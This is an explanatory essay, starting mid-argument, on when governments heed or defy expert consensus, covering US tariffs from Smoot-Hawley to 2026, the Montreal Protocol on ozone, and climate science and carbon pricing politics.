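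None of this separates signalling from pandering very well, since both involve politicians performing for voters. A better test would ask voters whether they like the policy of a politician who has defied the experts and, separately, whether they trust the politician. Pandering should raise trust mostly among voters who like the policy, while signalling should raise it even among those who dislike it, as long as they think an elite wanted the experts to win. If politicians are signalling, defiance should also lower trust among voters who are told that industry opposed the experts. Election results offer a rougher test, such as whether tariffs won votes in places where they brought no jobs.

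## Tariffs in the United States, 1930 to 2026

Economists agree more about tariffs than about most policies. American governments ignored that consensus in 1930, moved towards it for most of the next eighty years, and have moved away from it since 2018.

### What economists agree on

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago, formerly the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM), regularly asks a panel of prominent economists whether they agree with short policy statements. One statement in 2012 was that freer trade "improves productive efficiency and offers consumers better choices", and that the long-run gains are "much larger than any effects on employment". Another was that Americans had on average been better off with NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, than they would have been under the old rules. Of the 41 panellists, four did not answer, two were unsure and the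 other 35 agreed, according to The Justice's *Party like it's 1994, because protectionism is alive and well*.

The panel has been just as one-sided about particular tariffs. In 2016, while Donald Trump was campaigning against companies that moved production abroad, every economist disagreed that new or higher duties on products "such as air conditioners, cars, and cookies" would be a good idea, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Protectionism or Trade Freedom*. In March 2018, 65% of 43 economists strongly disagreed that "imposing new US tariffs on steel and aluminum will improve Americans' welfare", 28% disagreed and the other 7% did not respond, according to Political Wire's *Not a Single Economist Polled Backed Trump's Tariffs* (2018). *What Do Economists Think About Tariffs?*, by Heil, Höslinger and colleagues, summarises a separate 2025 survey in which American experts recommended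 low tariffs on European goods but expected higher ones.

Economists agree less about the size of the damage, which was the main point of debate at a conference described in the Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy* (2025). They also disagree about how other countries should respond. When the Clark Center (2025) asked its European panel whether countries hit by tariffs would be better off imposing targeted tariffs of their own, about 45% agreed and 34% disagreed.

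Most of these statements are also about averages. In 2012 the panellist Luigi Zingales commented that "the key word is on average", because trade has large effects on who gets what. Still, almost no economists favour tariffs for the sake of the people they protect, so the consensus is about policy as well as facts. However, only the 2016 statement was directly about whether tariffs were a good idea.

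### From Smoot-Hawley to presidential bargaining

In May 1930, 1,028 economists published a petition urging Congress to reject the Smoot-Hawley tariff bill and President Herbert Hoover to veto it. They warned that it would raise prices, shelter inefficient producers and provoke other countries to retaliate. The bill was originally meant to help farmers, but members of Congress traded votes to protect whatever their own districts produced, and the final version raised duties on hundreds of products. The Senate passed it by 44 votes to 42, and Hoover signed it in June.

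The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 raised the average duty on taxed imports from about 40% to 47%. The average reached 59% by 1932 because many duties were a fixed sum per unit and prices were falling. Canada and several European countries raised their own tariffs. The act was meant to help American farmers, but they depended heavily on exports, and it gave foreign governments a reason to keep their products out. Most economic historians don't think Smoot-Hawley caused the Great Depression, though it probably made it somewhat worse.

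The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 gave President Franklin Roosevelt the power for three years to cut any duty by up to half in return for cuts by other countries, without asking Congress to approve each deal. Congress repeatedly renewed this power. By the early 1950s the average duty on taxed imports had fallen to about 13%, although much of the fall came from inflation, which eroded duties set as fixed dollar amounts. Further rounds of international negotiation lowered tariffs further.

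Presidents answer to the whole country, so they had less reason than a member of Congress to protect one district's shoe factory. Bargaining also gave American exporters who wanted a lower tariff in France a reason to lobby for a lower one at home, so protected firms faced organised opponents for the first time. Both changes favoured lower tariffs without requiring Congress to understand economics better.

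But Congress had given authority over tariffs to the president, another elected politician, rather than to the judges or civil servants whom Maskin and Tirole would choose. The 1934 arrangement favoured economists' views only while presidents roughly shared them.

Later Congresses also made it easier for presidents to raise tariffs. A 1962 law let them do so to protect national security (Section 232). The Trade Act of 1974 let them raise tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices (Section 301) and, for up to 150 days, in a balance-of-payments crisis (Section 122). Presidents used these powers fairly sparingly until 2018.

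### What economists missed about trade with China

Chinese exports to the United States grew rapidly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In 2013 the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson showed how much this had hurt American towns whose factories made the same goods. Economists had generally expected workers who lost their jobs to move away or find other work within a few years. Many did neither, and employment in the worst-hit places was still low more than a decade later. Researchers call this the "China shock".

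Some economists had seen part of the problem. In his comment on the 2012 poll, Daron Acemoglu wrote that economists often understate the short-term employment costs of trade, though he thought these were probably smaller than the benefits. He said again that economists underestimate these costs in a later Clark Center poll on trade deals. But economists' overall view of trade remained positive. According to HuffPost's *The Wildcatters*, 83% of the panel agreed that past major trade deals had benefited most Americans, and 85% said the same of trade with China.

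The losers mostly went without compensation. In a 2012 poll, Robert Hall argued that the gains from trade are large enough to pay for help to displaced workers. This standard argument for free trade is probably correct, but it means only that the winners *could* pay. Christopher Udry noted in the same poll that some losers "have not in fact been compensated". The main federal programme for workers displaced by trade was small compared with their losses, and it stopped taking new applicants in 2022. The economist Michael Klein points out that many economists don't support completely free trade, and he warns that calls for it will sound tone-deaf to struggling workers.

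So a worker in one of these towns had good reason to distrust experts who said that trade made the country richer. The statement was true, but officials had used it to justify a policy that left the worker worse off. Economists now seem more willing to discuss that trade-off. In 2026, the Clark Center asked its *US Economic Experts Panel* whether some policies that could slow growth, including trade policies, are necessary to limit the further rise of populist movements.

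None of this shows that tariffs would repair the damage. A factory that closed in 2005 may stay closed even if Chinese goods become more expensive in 2018.

### The 2018 tariffs brought votes without jobs

In March 2018 President Trump announced tariffs of 25% on imported steel and 10% on aluminium on national security grounds. He then used the unfair-trade law against China, and by the end of 2019 the average American tariff on Chinese goods had risen from 3.1% to 21.0%. In the spring of 2018 more than 1,100 economists, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed a letter that repeated passages from the 1930 petition. Trump ignored it, as the National Taxpayers Union complained in *New Taxes on Steel and Aluminum Imports Will Hit Americans*. Autor voted against the tariffs in the panel's steel poll, but he allowed for what was probably the best economic case for them. Chicago Booth quotes him as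 saying they could be "a strategic gambit in a longer game" to deter abuse of trade agreements.

Trump's tariffs may have begun as a tactic, but they outlasted his first term. Joe Biden's administration kept them and added a few of its own (Froman 2026, *Trump's New Tariffs*). Removing a tariff is harder than declining to impose one, because firms have come to rely on it. Biden would also have risked looking soft on China if he had removed them.

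Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Help for the Heartland?*, measured how the 2018–19 tariffs affected jobs and votes. They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that form a local labour market. They calculated how much the new tariffs protected each industry, using the size of the tariff increases, the affected imports' previous market share, and how much the industry sold at home. An area's protection was the average across its industries, weighted by employment. They measured foreign retaliation in a similar way. Then they compared areas with more and less protection, allowing for industry mix, region and earlier trends.

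In the average area, the tariffs raised the share of people in work by 0.07 percentage points through 2023. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.1 points to a gain of about 0.2, so the tariffs created few jobs and possibly none. The researchers found no gain in manufacturing jobs. Sales rose in protected industries, but at least half of the increase came from higher prices, and firms increased their spending on machinery considerably more than their payrolls. Foreign retaliation reduced employment at first, especially in farming, but the effect faded. The government paid farmers more than $23 billion in compensation.

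The tariffs succeeded politically, raising Trump's share of the two-party vote in the 2020 and 2024 elections by an average of 0.81 percentage points compared with 2016 (with an uncertainty range of about 0.1 to 1.5 points). Retaliation lost him very few votes. The protected areas included several swing states. Autor and colleagues estimate that without the trade war Trump would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024 and won Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, by only about 4,000 votes.

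They also found a larger gain in places the China shock had hit hard, at 1.07 points compared with 0.46 elsewhere. They interpret this as voters there rewarding Trump for confronting China. But those places also received more than twice as much protection, which is enough to explain the difference. The figures don't show that a given amount of protection won more votes there.

The method also can't detect effects that were the same everywhere, because it compares areas with one another. If tariffs raised prices across the country and lost Trump votes equally in every area, the comparison would miss the loss. Earlier studies found that retaliation contributed to sizeable Republican losses in the 2018 midterm elections. The safest conclusion is that tariffs won votes in protected areas relative to other areas, and that new jobs don't explain why.

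### The 2025 tariffs and the Supreme Court

Trump went much further after returning to office in January 2025. He relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president regulate imports during a declared emergency but does not mention tariffs. He used it first against Canada, Mexico and China, then in April against almost every country. The average tariff rose from 2.6% in January to 13% in December, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Poll Shows Americans Across Party Lines Tie Tariffs to Affordability*. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, estimates that the emergency tariffs cost each household 1,000 dollars that year.

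In April 2025, economists including the Nobel laureates James Heckman and Vernon Smith signed a declaration against the tariffs, warning of higher prices and a self-inflicted recession. Prices rose, but by a little less than many economists had predicted that spring, according to the Clark Center's account of its conference. One reason was that importers paid much less than the official rates. In July the official average was about 20%, but importers paid about 11%, partly because some goods were exempt and those already at sea were charged the old rates.

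On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) reports. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the six justices in the majority reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not necessarily include a power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The economists got much of what they wanted, but the ruling was about who may impose tariffs, and it left the president free to impose them under other laws.

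Trump immediately imposed a 10% tariff under Section 122, the balance-of-payments law. Economists again argued their case in court, in a tariff-case brief that the Liberty Justice Center (2026) published that April. The trade court held the Section 122 tariffs illegal too, but they stayed in place during the appeal (Columbia Law School, *Beyond Unprecedented*, 2026). When they expired in July, the administration imposed new double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries (ABC News, *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*, 2026).

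On 25 November the administration proposed new duties of 15% to 35% on goods from China, the European Union and 12 other trading partners, accusing them of overproducing manufactured goods. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) estimates that the duties could cover about three-fifths of American imports. A hearing is due on 25 January, so they probably won't take effect before February. *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (Rainey, 2026) puts the average tariff at about 12% in late November and cites a forecast that the new duties will raise it back above 14%.

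The administration says it wants to bring back manufacturing, but so far the results are poor. Froman reports that manufacturing fell from 10.7% of the economy in early 2017 to 9.4% in mid-2026, that manufacturing employment has been flat since January 2025, and that spending on factory construction was down 22% from a year earlier. Manufacturing might have shrunk anyway, and new factories take years to plan and build. But the tariff increases began in 2018, and Autor and colleagues found no delayed gain from the first five years.

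Congress could end the tariffs by passing a law. The Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but Marketplace expects some of them to support tariffs on China, and Trump can veto a repeal. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, although Congress delegated these powers by ordinary majorities. Its emergency laws of the 1970s originally let the two houses end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't reserve such a veto for itself, which made delegated powers much harder to take back.

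### What voters wanted from tariffs

A politician could find public support for different tariff policies by choosing different questions. In February 2025 the Hoover Institution (2025) asked 1,645 adults whether they supported raising tariffs on foreign goods, and 34% said yes, 43% said no and 22% weren't sure. When it offered the same people a choice of policies, 52% wanted to raise tariffs only to match those that other countries charge, and 15% wanted to lower them regardless of what other countries did.

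Public support for tariffs also depends on which country they target. Stanford Public Pulse reviewed national polls and found that Americans generally view tariffs more negatively than positively, except for those on China. In a large 2019 survey, half of respondents supported tariffs on Chinese goods, but only 34% supported the steel and aluminium tariffs, which also applied to Canada and Mexico.

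Opinion on tariffs also divides by party. In April 2025, 82% of Democrats opposed tariffs and 55% of Republicans supported them, according to AP-NORC's *Three-quarters of the public expect tariffs to increase consumer prices*. Many people are wrong about who pays. Nearly half of Americans see tariffs as a tax on foreign products, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Americans Really Think About Trade and Tariffs* cites research finding that Americans bore at least 90% of the cost.

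Few voters seem to treat tariffs as a priority, though pollsters rarely ask. In Verasight's *Americans most expect tariffs to hit the national economy*, a poll from April 2025, about 64% expected the new tariffs to affect the national economy, but only 17% said the tariffs would affect whether they voted for the administration's side in the midterms. Tariffs can still hurt a president by raising prices, which voters care about. By early 2026, 56% of Americans said the tariffs hurt the economy, according to Reason's *Most Americans Hate Trump's Tariffs* (2026). In the midterms, about two-thirds of voters said Trump's policies had made the economy worse.

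Residents of protected areas were no more likely than others to say that their household income had risen, which makes the Republican gains there harder to explain by ignorance alone. Autor and colleagues also cite a national poll from August 2019 in which 80% of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60% of Republicans agreed that American consumers had to pay for them. Many people apparently valued the tariffs as a stand against China and accepted that they would cost money.

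That is political signalling in the broad sense, because voters could see from the tariffs whose side Trump was on. It is weaker evidence for the model in which politicians defy experts to look honest, because in that model voters would prefer a different policy. In the 2019 poll, 86% of Republican voters thought it necessary to confront China over trade, so Trump may simply have been giving them the policy they wanted. The study did not measure whether tariffs made voters think he was more honest or independent.

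Signalling to voters explains Trump's second term less well. He can't run for president again, so he has less to gain from impressing voters, yet he has raised tariffs much further than in his first term. He also announced the latest round three weeks after his party lost both houses of Congress. He has argued for tariffs since the 1980s, and the most likely explanation for the tariffs of 2025 and 2026 is that he sincerely disagrees with the economists. Electoral incentives better explain why Biden kept tariffs he had criticised as a candidate.

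Economists could probably do little to change the mind of a president who has heard their arguments for forty years and doesn't believe them. Trying harder to persuade the public might not help much either, since most Americans already think the tariffs are harmful. Economists would have more to gain from persuading Congress to take back some of the power over tariffs that it gave away, which majorities of Americans say they want.

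## The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Governments signed it before the science was settled, although people usually say they acted afterward. Every country has since joined, and people who propose treaties on other dangers, including AI, often cite it as a model.

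### From a theory to a treaty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a short paper in *Nature* about where CFCs end up. The gases barely react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so over many years they drift up into the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Ultraviolet light there breaks the CFCs apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). The resulting chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The same chlorine atom can therefore destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a more stable compound.

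Americans soon bought far fewer spray cans, although nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Within about a year, Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest aerosol maker, had abandoned CFCs and Oregon had banned them in spray cans, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*. A federal ban on nearly all CFC aerosols followed in October 1978. Companies could comply cheaply because other propellants and pump sprays already existed. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by 1984 world production had passed its pre-ban level.

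Meanwhile, scientific estimates of ozone loss had become less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%. When governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, they promised to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted everyone to ban CFC aerosols, as most of them already had. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and its factories were producing well below that level.

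Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted this. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, others thought winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, and others suspected the solar cycle. An American expedition in 1986 found evidence for the chlorine explanation but didn't end the argument.

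The negotiators therefore left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their discussions. They relied on a 1986 assessment by about 150 scientists, which estimated that releasing CFCs at the 1980 rate would thin the ozone layer by about 9% by the second half of the 21st century. Scientists broadly agreed that CFCs could destroy ozone and were building up in the atmosphere, but they disagreed about how much ozone the world would lose and had no firm evidence of losses outside Antarctica.

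Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Research aircraft were flying into the ozone hole that same month, and scientists announced two weeks later that the measurements pointed strongly to chlorine as the cause. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 14 March 1988. The next day the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole. The panel also found that ozone over much of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3% since 1969.

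### Why DuPont changed sides

Only five companies made CFCs in the United States, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont had promised in 1975 to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they were dangerous, but for the next decade it argued that the evidence was too weak. It also cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation began to look unlikely. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal.

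In September 1986 DuPont and an alliance of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs backed international limits. One reason was the new assessment. Another was an environmental group's lawsuit, which was pushing the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) towards new domestic rules. Those rules would have bound only American companies, whereas a treaty would also bind their European competitors. DuPont could also expect to do well in a market for substitutes, which would favour companies with large laboratories. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so the risk was small.

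At that point DuPont wanted only to limit growth. On 4 March 1988, with the treaty already signed, its chairman was still telling senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Commercial interest may well explain the change in 1986, but it explains this one less easily, since substitutes can't have become much more profitable in three weeks. The new evidence probably did matter to DuPont, but the company already expected to lose half its market.

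Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, accepts some truth in the claim that regulators forced industry to invent the substitutes, but stresses the companies' technological power. The companies knew better than any government which substitutes would work and how soon, so they had much influence over which targets looked realistic.

### Why Reagan agreed

The economic case was lopsided. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, sets out the figures from an EPA analysis of what the treaty would do for the United States, in 1985 dollars:

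| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US |
|---|---|---|
| All members carry out the treaty | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| Only the United States makes the cuts | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer, including more than five million deaths by 2165. An estimate over nearly two centuries is very uncertain and depends on how much a death avoided in 2100 is worth today. But the estimated benefits were 170 times the costs, so the EPA could have overstated them a hundredfold and the treaty would still have been worth signing. The United States would have gained even by acting alone, though it would have lost more than 60% of the benefit because other countries would have kept releasing CFCs.

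The EPA published its final figures in 1988, too late to influence the negotiations. But in 1987 President Ronald Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers did its own study, which also found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls.

Several senior officials still objected, including the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, and the president's science adviser. In May 1987 newspapers reported that Hodel favoured "personal protection", meaning hats, sunglasses and sunscreen. Environmentalists and cartoonists ridiculed the idea, and Hodel complained that he had been misrepresented. The secretary of state, George Shultz, and the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, wanted strong controls, and the Senate had voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging such controls. In June Reagan sided with Shultz and Thomas.

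Sunstein later gave cost-benefit thinking much of the credit for Reagan's decision, in a newspaper article summarised in Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012). Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave more credit to a coalition of scientists and officials who had pressed for an ambitious treaty despite resistance from the White House. Reagan had also had skin cancers removed from his nose, and people have long speculated that this influenced him.

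Whatever his motives, Reagan had little to gain by defying the scientists. Voters could easily picture skin cancer, neither party had made opposition to the treaty part of its identity, and the largest producer was no longer asking for protection. Few people would have to change how they lived, since refrigerators could keep food cold with a different gas. Carbon dioxide is much harder to control because it comes from burning the fuels that run most of the economy.

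### How the treaty works

The original protocol froze the consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then required cuts of 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. It also froze halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. The 50% figure was a compromise with no specific scientific basis. The United States had proposed eventual cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community had wanted little more than a freeze. Even with a 50% cut, chlorine would have kept building up in the stratosphere.

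The treaty succeeded because its members could tighten it easily. A two-thirds majority can adopt faster cuts to a chemical the treaty already covers if members can't reach consensus, subject to some further conditions. This "adjustment" binds every member without going back to national parliaments. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The 2016 Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate.

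Member countries also need to know when to tighten the rules, so the treaty requires expert assessments at least every four years. One panel covers the atmosphere, another the effects on health and the environment, and a third technology and costs. Many of the technology panel's experts have come from industry, including engineers who know whether a particular use of CFCs can be replaced yet. Governments therefore received regular advice on both the dangers and what could feasibly be done about them.

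Trade rules gave countries a reason to join the treaty. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell CFCs to them or import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A country that stayed out to make cheap CFCs for export would have fewer buyers as more countries joined. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), treats the threat of these restrictions as central to the treaty's success because it removed the advantage of leaving the cuts to other countries.

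Poorer countries that used little CFC got ten extra years to comply. China and India still did not join, objecting that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay for the more expensive substitutes. In 1990 the treaty's members set up the Multilateral Fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

Governments don't always provide as much money as experts estimate is needed. The technology panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, almost half of it left over from earlier years, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The secretariat calls the sum adequate. The large carryover suggests that the fund has had trouble spending its money, which may partly explain why members agreed on so much less than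 the estimate.

### Who deserves the credit

Political scientists often use the ozone treaty to illustrate the theory of epistemic communities, or expert networks, which Peter Haas set out in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). Governments facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what is in their own interest, so they turn to experts. By explaining what is causing the problem, the experts shape what governments decide they want. Some experts take jobs or advisory posts in government, which makes their influence last. If their colleagues abroad give the same advice, several governments will move in the same direction. The theory therefore predicts that governments will act earlier and more strictly where the network has better access to them.

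In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas applied the idea of an epistemic community to the ozone negotiations. He found that the network gathered evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies, which affected both the timing and the strictness of the rules. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the members according to Haas, including Molina, Rowland and Farman, but also Benedick and his superior at the State Department. If the network included the diplomats who ran the negotiations, some of its success was the work of those diplomats.

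Sunstein and Barrett instead emphasise what each country stood to gain. The United States pushed for the treaty because the benefits to Americans were enormous and the costs small. This account can also explain a reversal in Sunstein's comparison. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) points out that the United States led on ozone and resisted binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain did the opposite. American climate scientists were just as distinguished as American ozone scientists, so expertise alone doesn't explain why the United States treated the two problems differently.

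But Britain's position on ozone is hard to explain by costs and benefits too. British people also get skin cancer, and CFC controls would have been cheap there as well. The British government may have cared more about its chemical exports, or it may never have compared the costs and benefits. Daniel Magraw, in a reply published with a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable enough to explain this much. Sunstein did not claim that every official relied on a formal calculation.

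Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that how people presented the evidence mattered as much as the evidence itself. Forecasts of ozone loss varied between models, which made them easy to attack. EPA staff drew attention instead to the amount of chlorine accumulating in the atmosphere, which was simpler to calculate. CFCs last so long that keeping their concentration steady would take a cut of about 85%, so a freeze on production looked inadequate. Litfin also thinks the ozone hole made negotiators more willing to act as a precaution, even though they had officially set it aside. That is plausible, since much the same governments had failed to agree on any limits just before the hole's discovery, but it is hard to prove because the new assessment and industry's change of position came in the same two years.

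The cost-benefit account seems to best explain why a strong treaty was achievable. But the American figures came from an agency that had spent years working with atmospheric scientists, and without those scientists nobody would have known that a treaty would have benefits. Haas and Litfin better explain why the United States saw its interest sooner than Britain did.

### Recovery

Treaty members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. The 2022 scientific assessment, the latest published in full, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the 2026 assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according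 to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The ozone hole still varies a lot with the weather. In 2025 it was one of the weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization's ozone bulletin (2026). In 2026 it was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The American agency NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The agency still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. If chlorine had been at its 2000 level, the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

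The treaty still lets companies make ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material for other products, an exemption that now looks like a mistake. It was based on experts' assumptions that only 0.5% of the chemicals would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that these assumptions were wrong. Together with debris from spacecraft, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

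## Climate science and carbon pricing

Experts have reached both a factual and a policy consensus on climate change. Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas, and economists agree that governments should put a price on the emissions. Nearly every government accepts the science, at least officially, but the World Bank found in 2025 that only about 28% of the world's emissions carried a direct carbon price.

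### What climate scientists agree on

The well-known 97% consensus figure came from papers published up to 2011. *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (Lynas, Houlton and Perry, 2021) updated it with a random sample of 3,000 abstracts from 88,125 published since 2012. The study excluded 282 that were not about the climate itself, such as studies of public attitudes. Only four of the remaining 2,718 disputed that humans are causing the warming. That is 99.85% agreement if every paper that raises no objection counts as agreeing.

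About 1,870 of the 2,718 papers took no position on the cause of the warming, and only 19 stated outright that humans are the main cause. If the papers that took no position are excluded, as in the earlier count, agreement is still 99.5%. The team also searched the whole collection for words that sceptical papers tend to use, such as "cosmic" and "rays", read the 1,000 abstracts most likely to be sceptical, and found 28 that were. The physical evidence is a better reason to believe the conclusion than any count of papers, and in 2021 the IPCC called human influence on the warming "unequivocal".

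In *Beyond counting climate consensus*, Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues object that these counts are repeatedly used to defend a minimal claim, and that they distract from arguments about values and policy. Reiner Grundmann adds, in *Campaigning on climate science consensus may backfire* (2017), that campaigners stretch the 97% figure to cover "complex topics like extreme weather events". Scientists do agree less about how severe climate change will be. The IPCC's likely range for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 2.5°C to 4°C, and where the true value lies matters to a government choosing between modest and drastic emissions cuts.

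### What economists agree on

If a government charges $50 for each ton of carbon dioxide emitted, a factory that can avoid a ton for $20 will do so, while one that would have to spend $200 will pay the charge. Emissions fall where cutting them is cheapest, and officials don't need to know each factory's costs. A government can get a similar result with cap and trade, in which it issues a limited number of permits and lets companies buy and sell them.

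In January 2019, 27 Nobel laureates, all four living former chairs of the Federal Reserve and 15 former chairs of the president's Council of Economic Advisers endorsed a carbon tax in the Climate Leadership Council's *Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends*. More than 3,500 economists had signed by later that year, according to Harnish (2019), in *Taxing Away the Problem*. They made five recommendations:

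1. The United States should tax carbon, as the most cost-effective way to cut emissions.
2. The tax should rise every year until emissions meet the goal, without increasing the government's total revenue.
3. It should replace less efficient carbon regulations.
4. A charge at the border should protect American firms from competitors in countries without a similar price.
5. The government should return all the money to citizens in equal payments.

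Kaufman (2019), in *Leading Economists Offer 5 Carbon Tax Recommendations*, counts only three and a half of the five recommendations as basic principles of economics. Returning the tax revenue in equal payments, for example, is a choice about fairness. Many economists would rather use the revenue to cut taxes on work or investment, which could do more for growth but less for poor families.

*The Most Equitable Climate Solution* (Laursen, 2019) describes the statement's organiser as a "Republican-heavy coalition" of energy companies, environmental groups and economists. George Shultz, who had pressed Reagan to support the ozone treaty, was one of the plan's main authors. But some of the corporate support was weak. In 2021 Greenpeace released a secret recording in which an ExxonMobil lobbyist said the company's support for a carbon tax was a talking point because no such tax would ever pass.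 The coalition then suspended ExxonMobil, one of its founding members.

### Congress and carbon limits, 1997 to 2010

In July 1997, a few months before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate limits on greenhouse gases, the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution 95 to 0. Senators opposed any treaty that would bind rich countries but not developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

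The senators objected to Kyoto's cost and to who would bear it, but did not deny the science. Unequal treatment can't have been their whole objection, because the Senate had unanimously approved an ozone treaty that gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. The ozone treaty was cheap, while in Sunstein's comparison Kyoto would have cost the United States about $325 billion and brought it about $12 billion in benefits. Those figures exclude benefits to other countries, but senators are accountable only to Americans.

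Congress came closest to a national carbon price with the Waxman-Markey cap-and-trade bill, which the House passed by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. Only eight Republicans supported it. A coalition of environmental groups and large companies, including DuPont, had helped to shape the bill, and its sponsors planned to give away most of the permits at first to win over industry. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost the average household about $175 in 2020, after accounting for its benefits to households, and would leave the poorest fifth slightly better off. Opponents called it "cap and tax", and Democrats from coal and oil states were also reluctant to support it. The Senate's leaders abandoned it in July 2010 without a vote.

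The political scientist Theda Skocpol later blamed the campaign's strategy. She argued that its leaders bargained with companies in Washington and did little to organise voters, while conservative activists were making it dangerous for Republicans to cooperate. John McCain, who had sponsored a cap-and-trade bill in 2003 and supported the policy in his 2008 presidential campaign, did not support this bill. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who favoured a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary with 29% of the vote, though he had angered conservatives on other issues too.

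### How Republican voters became sceptical

In 1997 Gallup found that about half of each party's supporters thought global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans. The scientific evidence had become stronger over that period, so new doubts among scientists do not explain the decline among Republicans.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, attribute much of the change to party cues, especially those from the opposing party. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 with a computer analysis of news coverage. Scepticism, including among Republicans, moved with what party leaders said in the news, and the link was strongest for Democratic leaders. On this account, when Democrats such as Al Gore became the most prominent advocates on climate change, Republican voters came to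 see it as a Democratic issue. Because something else could have influenced both the polls and the news coverage, the researchers also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited online, which gave further evidence that the cues themselves change opinions.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared doubts about climate change with doubts about evolution, another subject on which scientists agree. Conservatives who follow political news closely are more likely than other conservatives to doubt climate change, but no more or less likely to doubt evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted science, we would not expect this difference.

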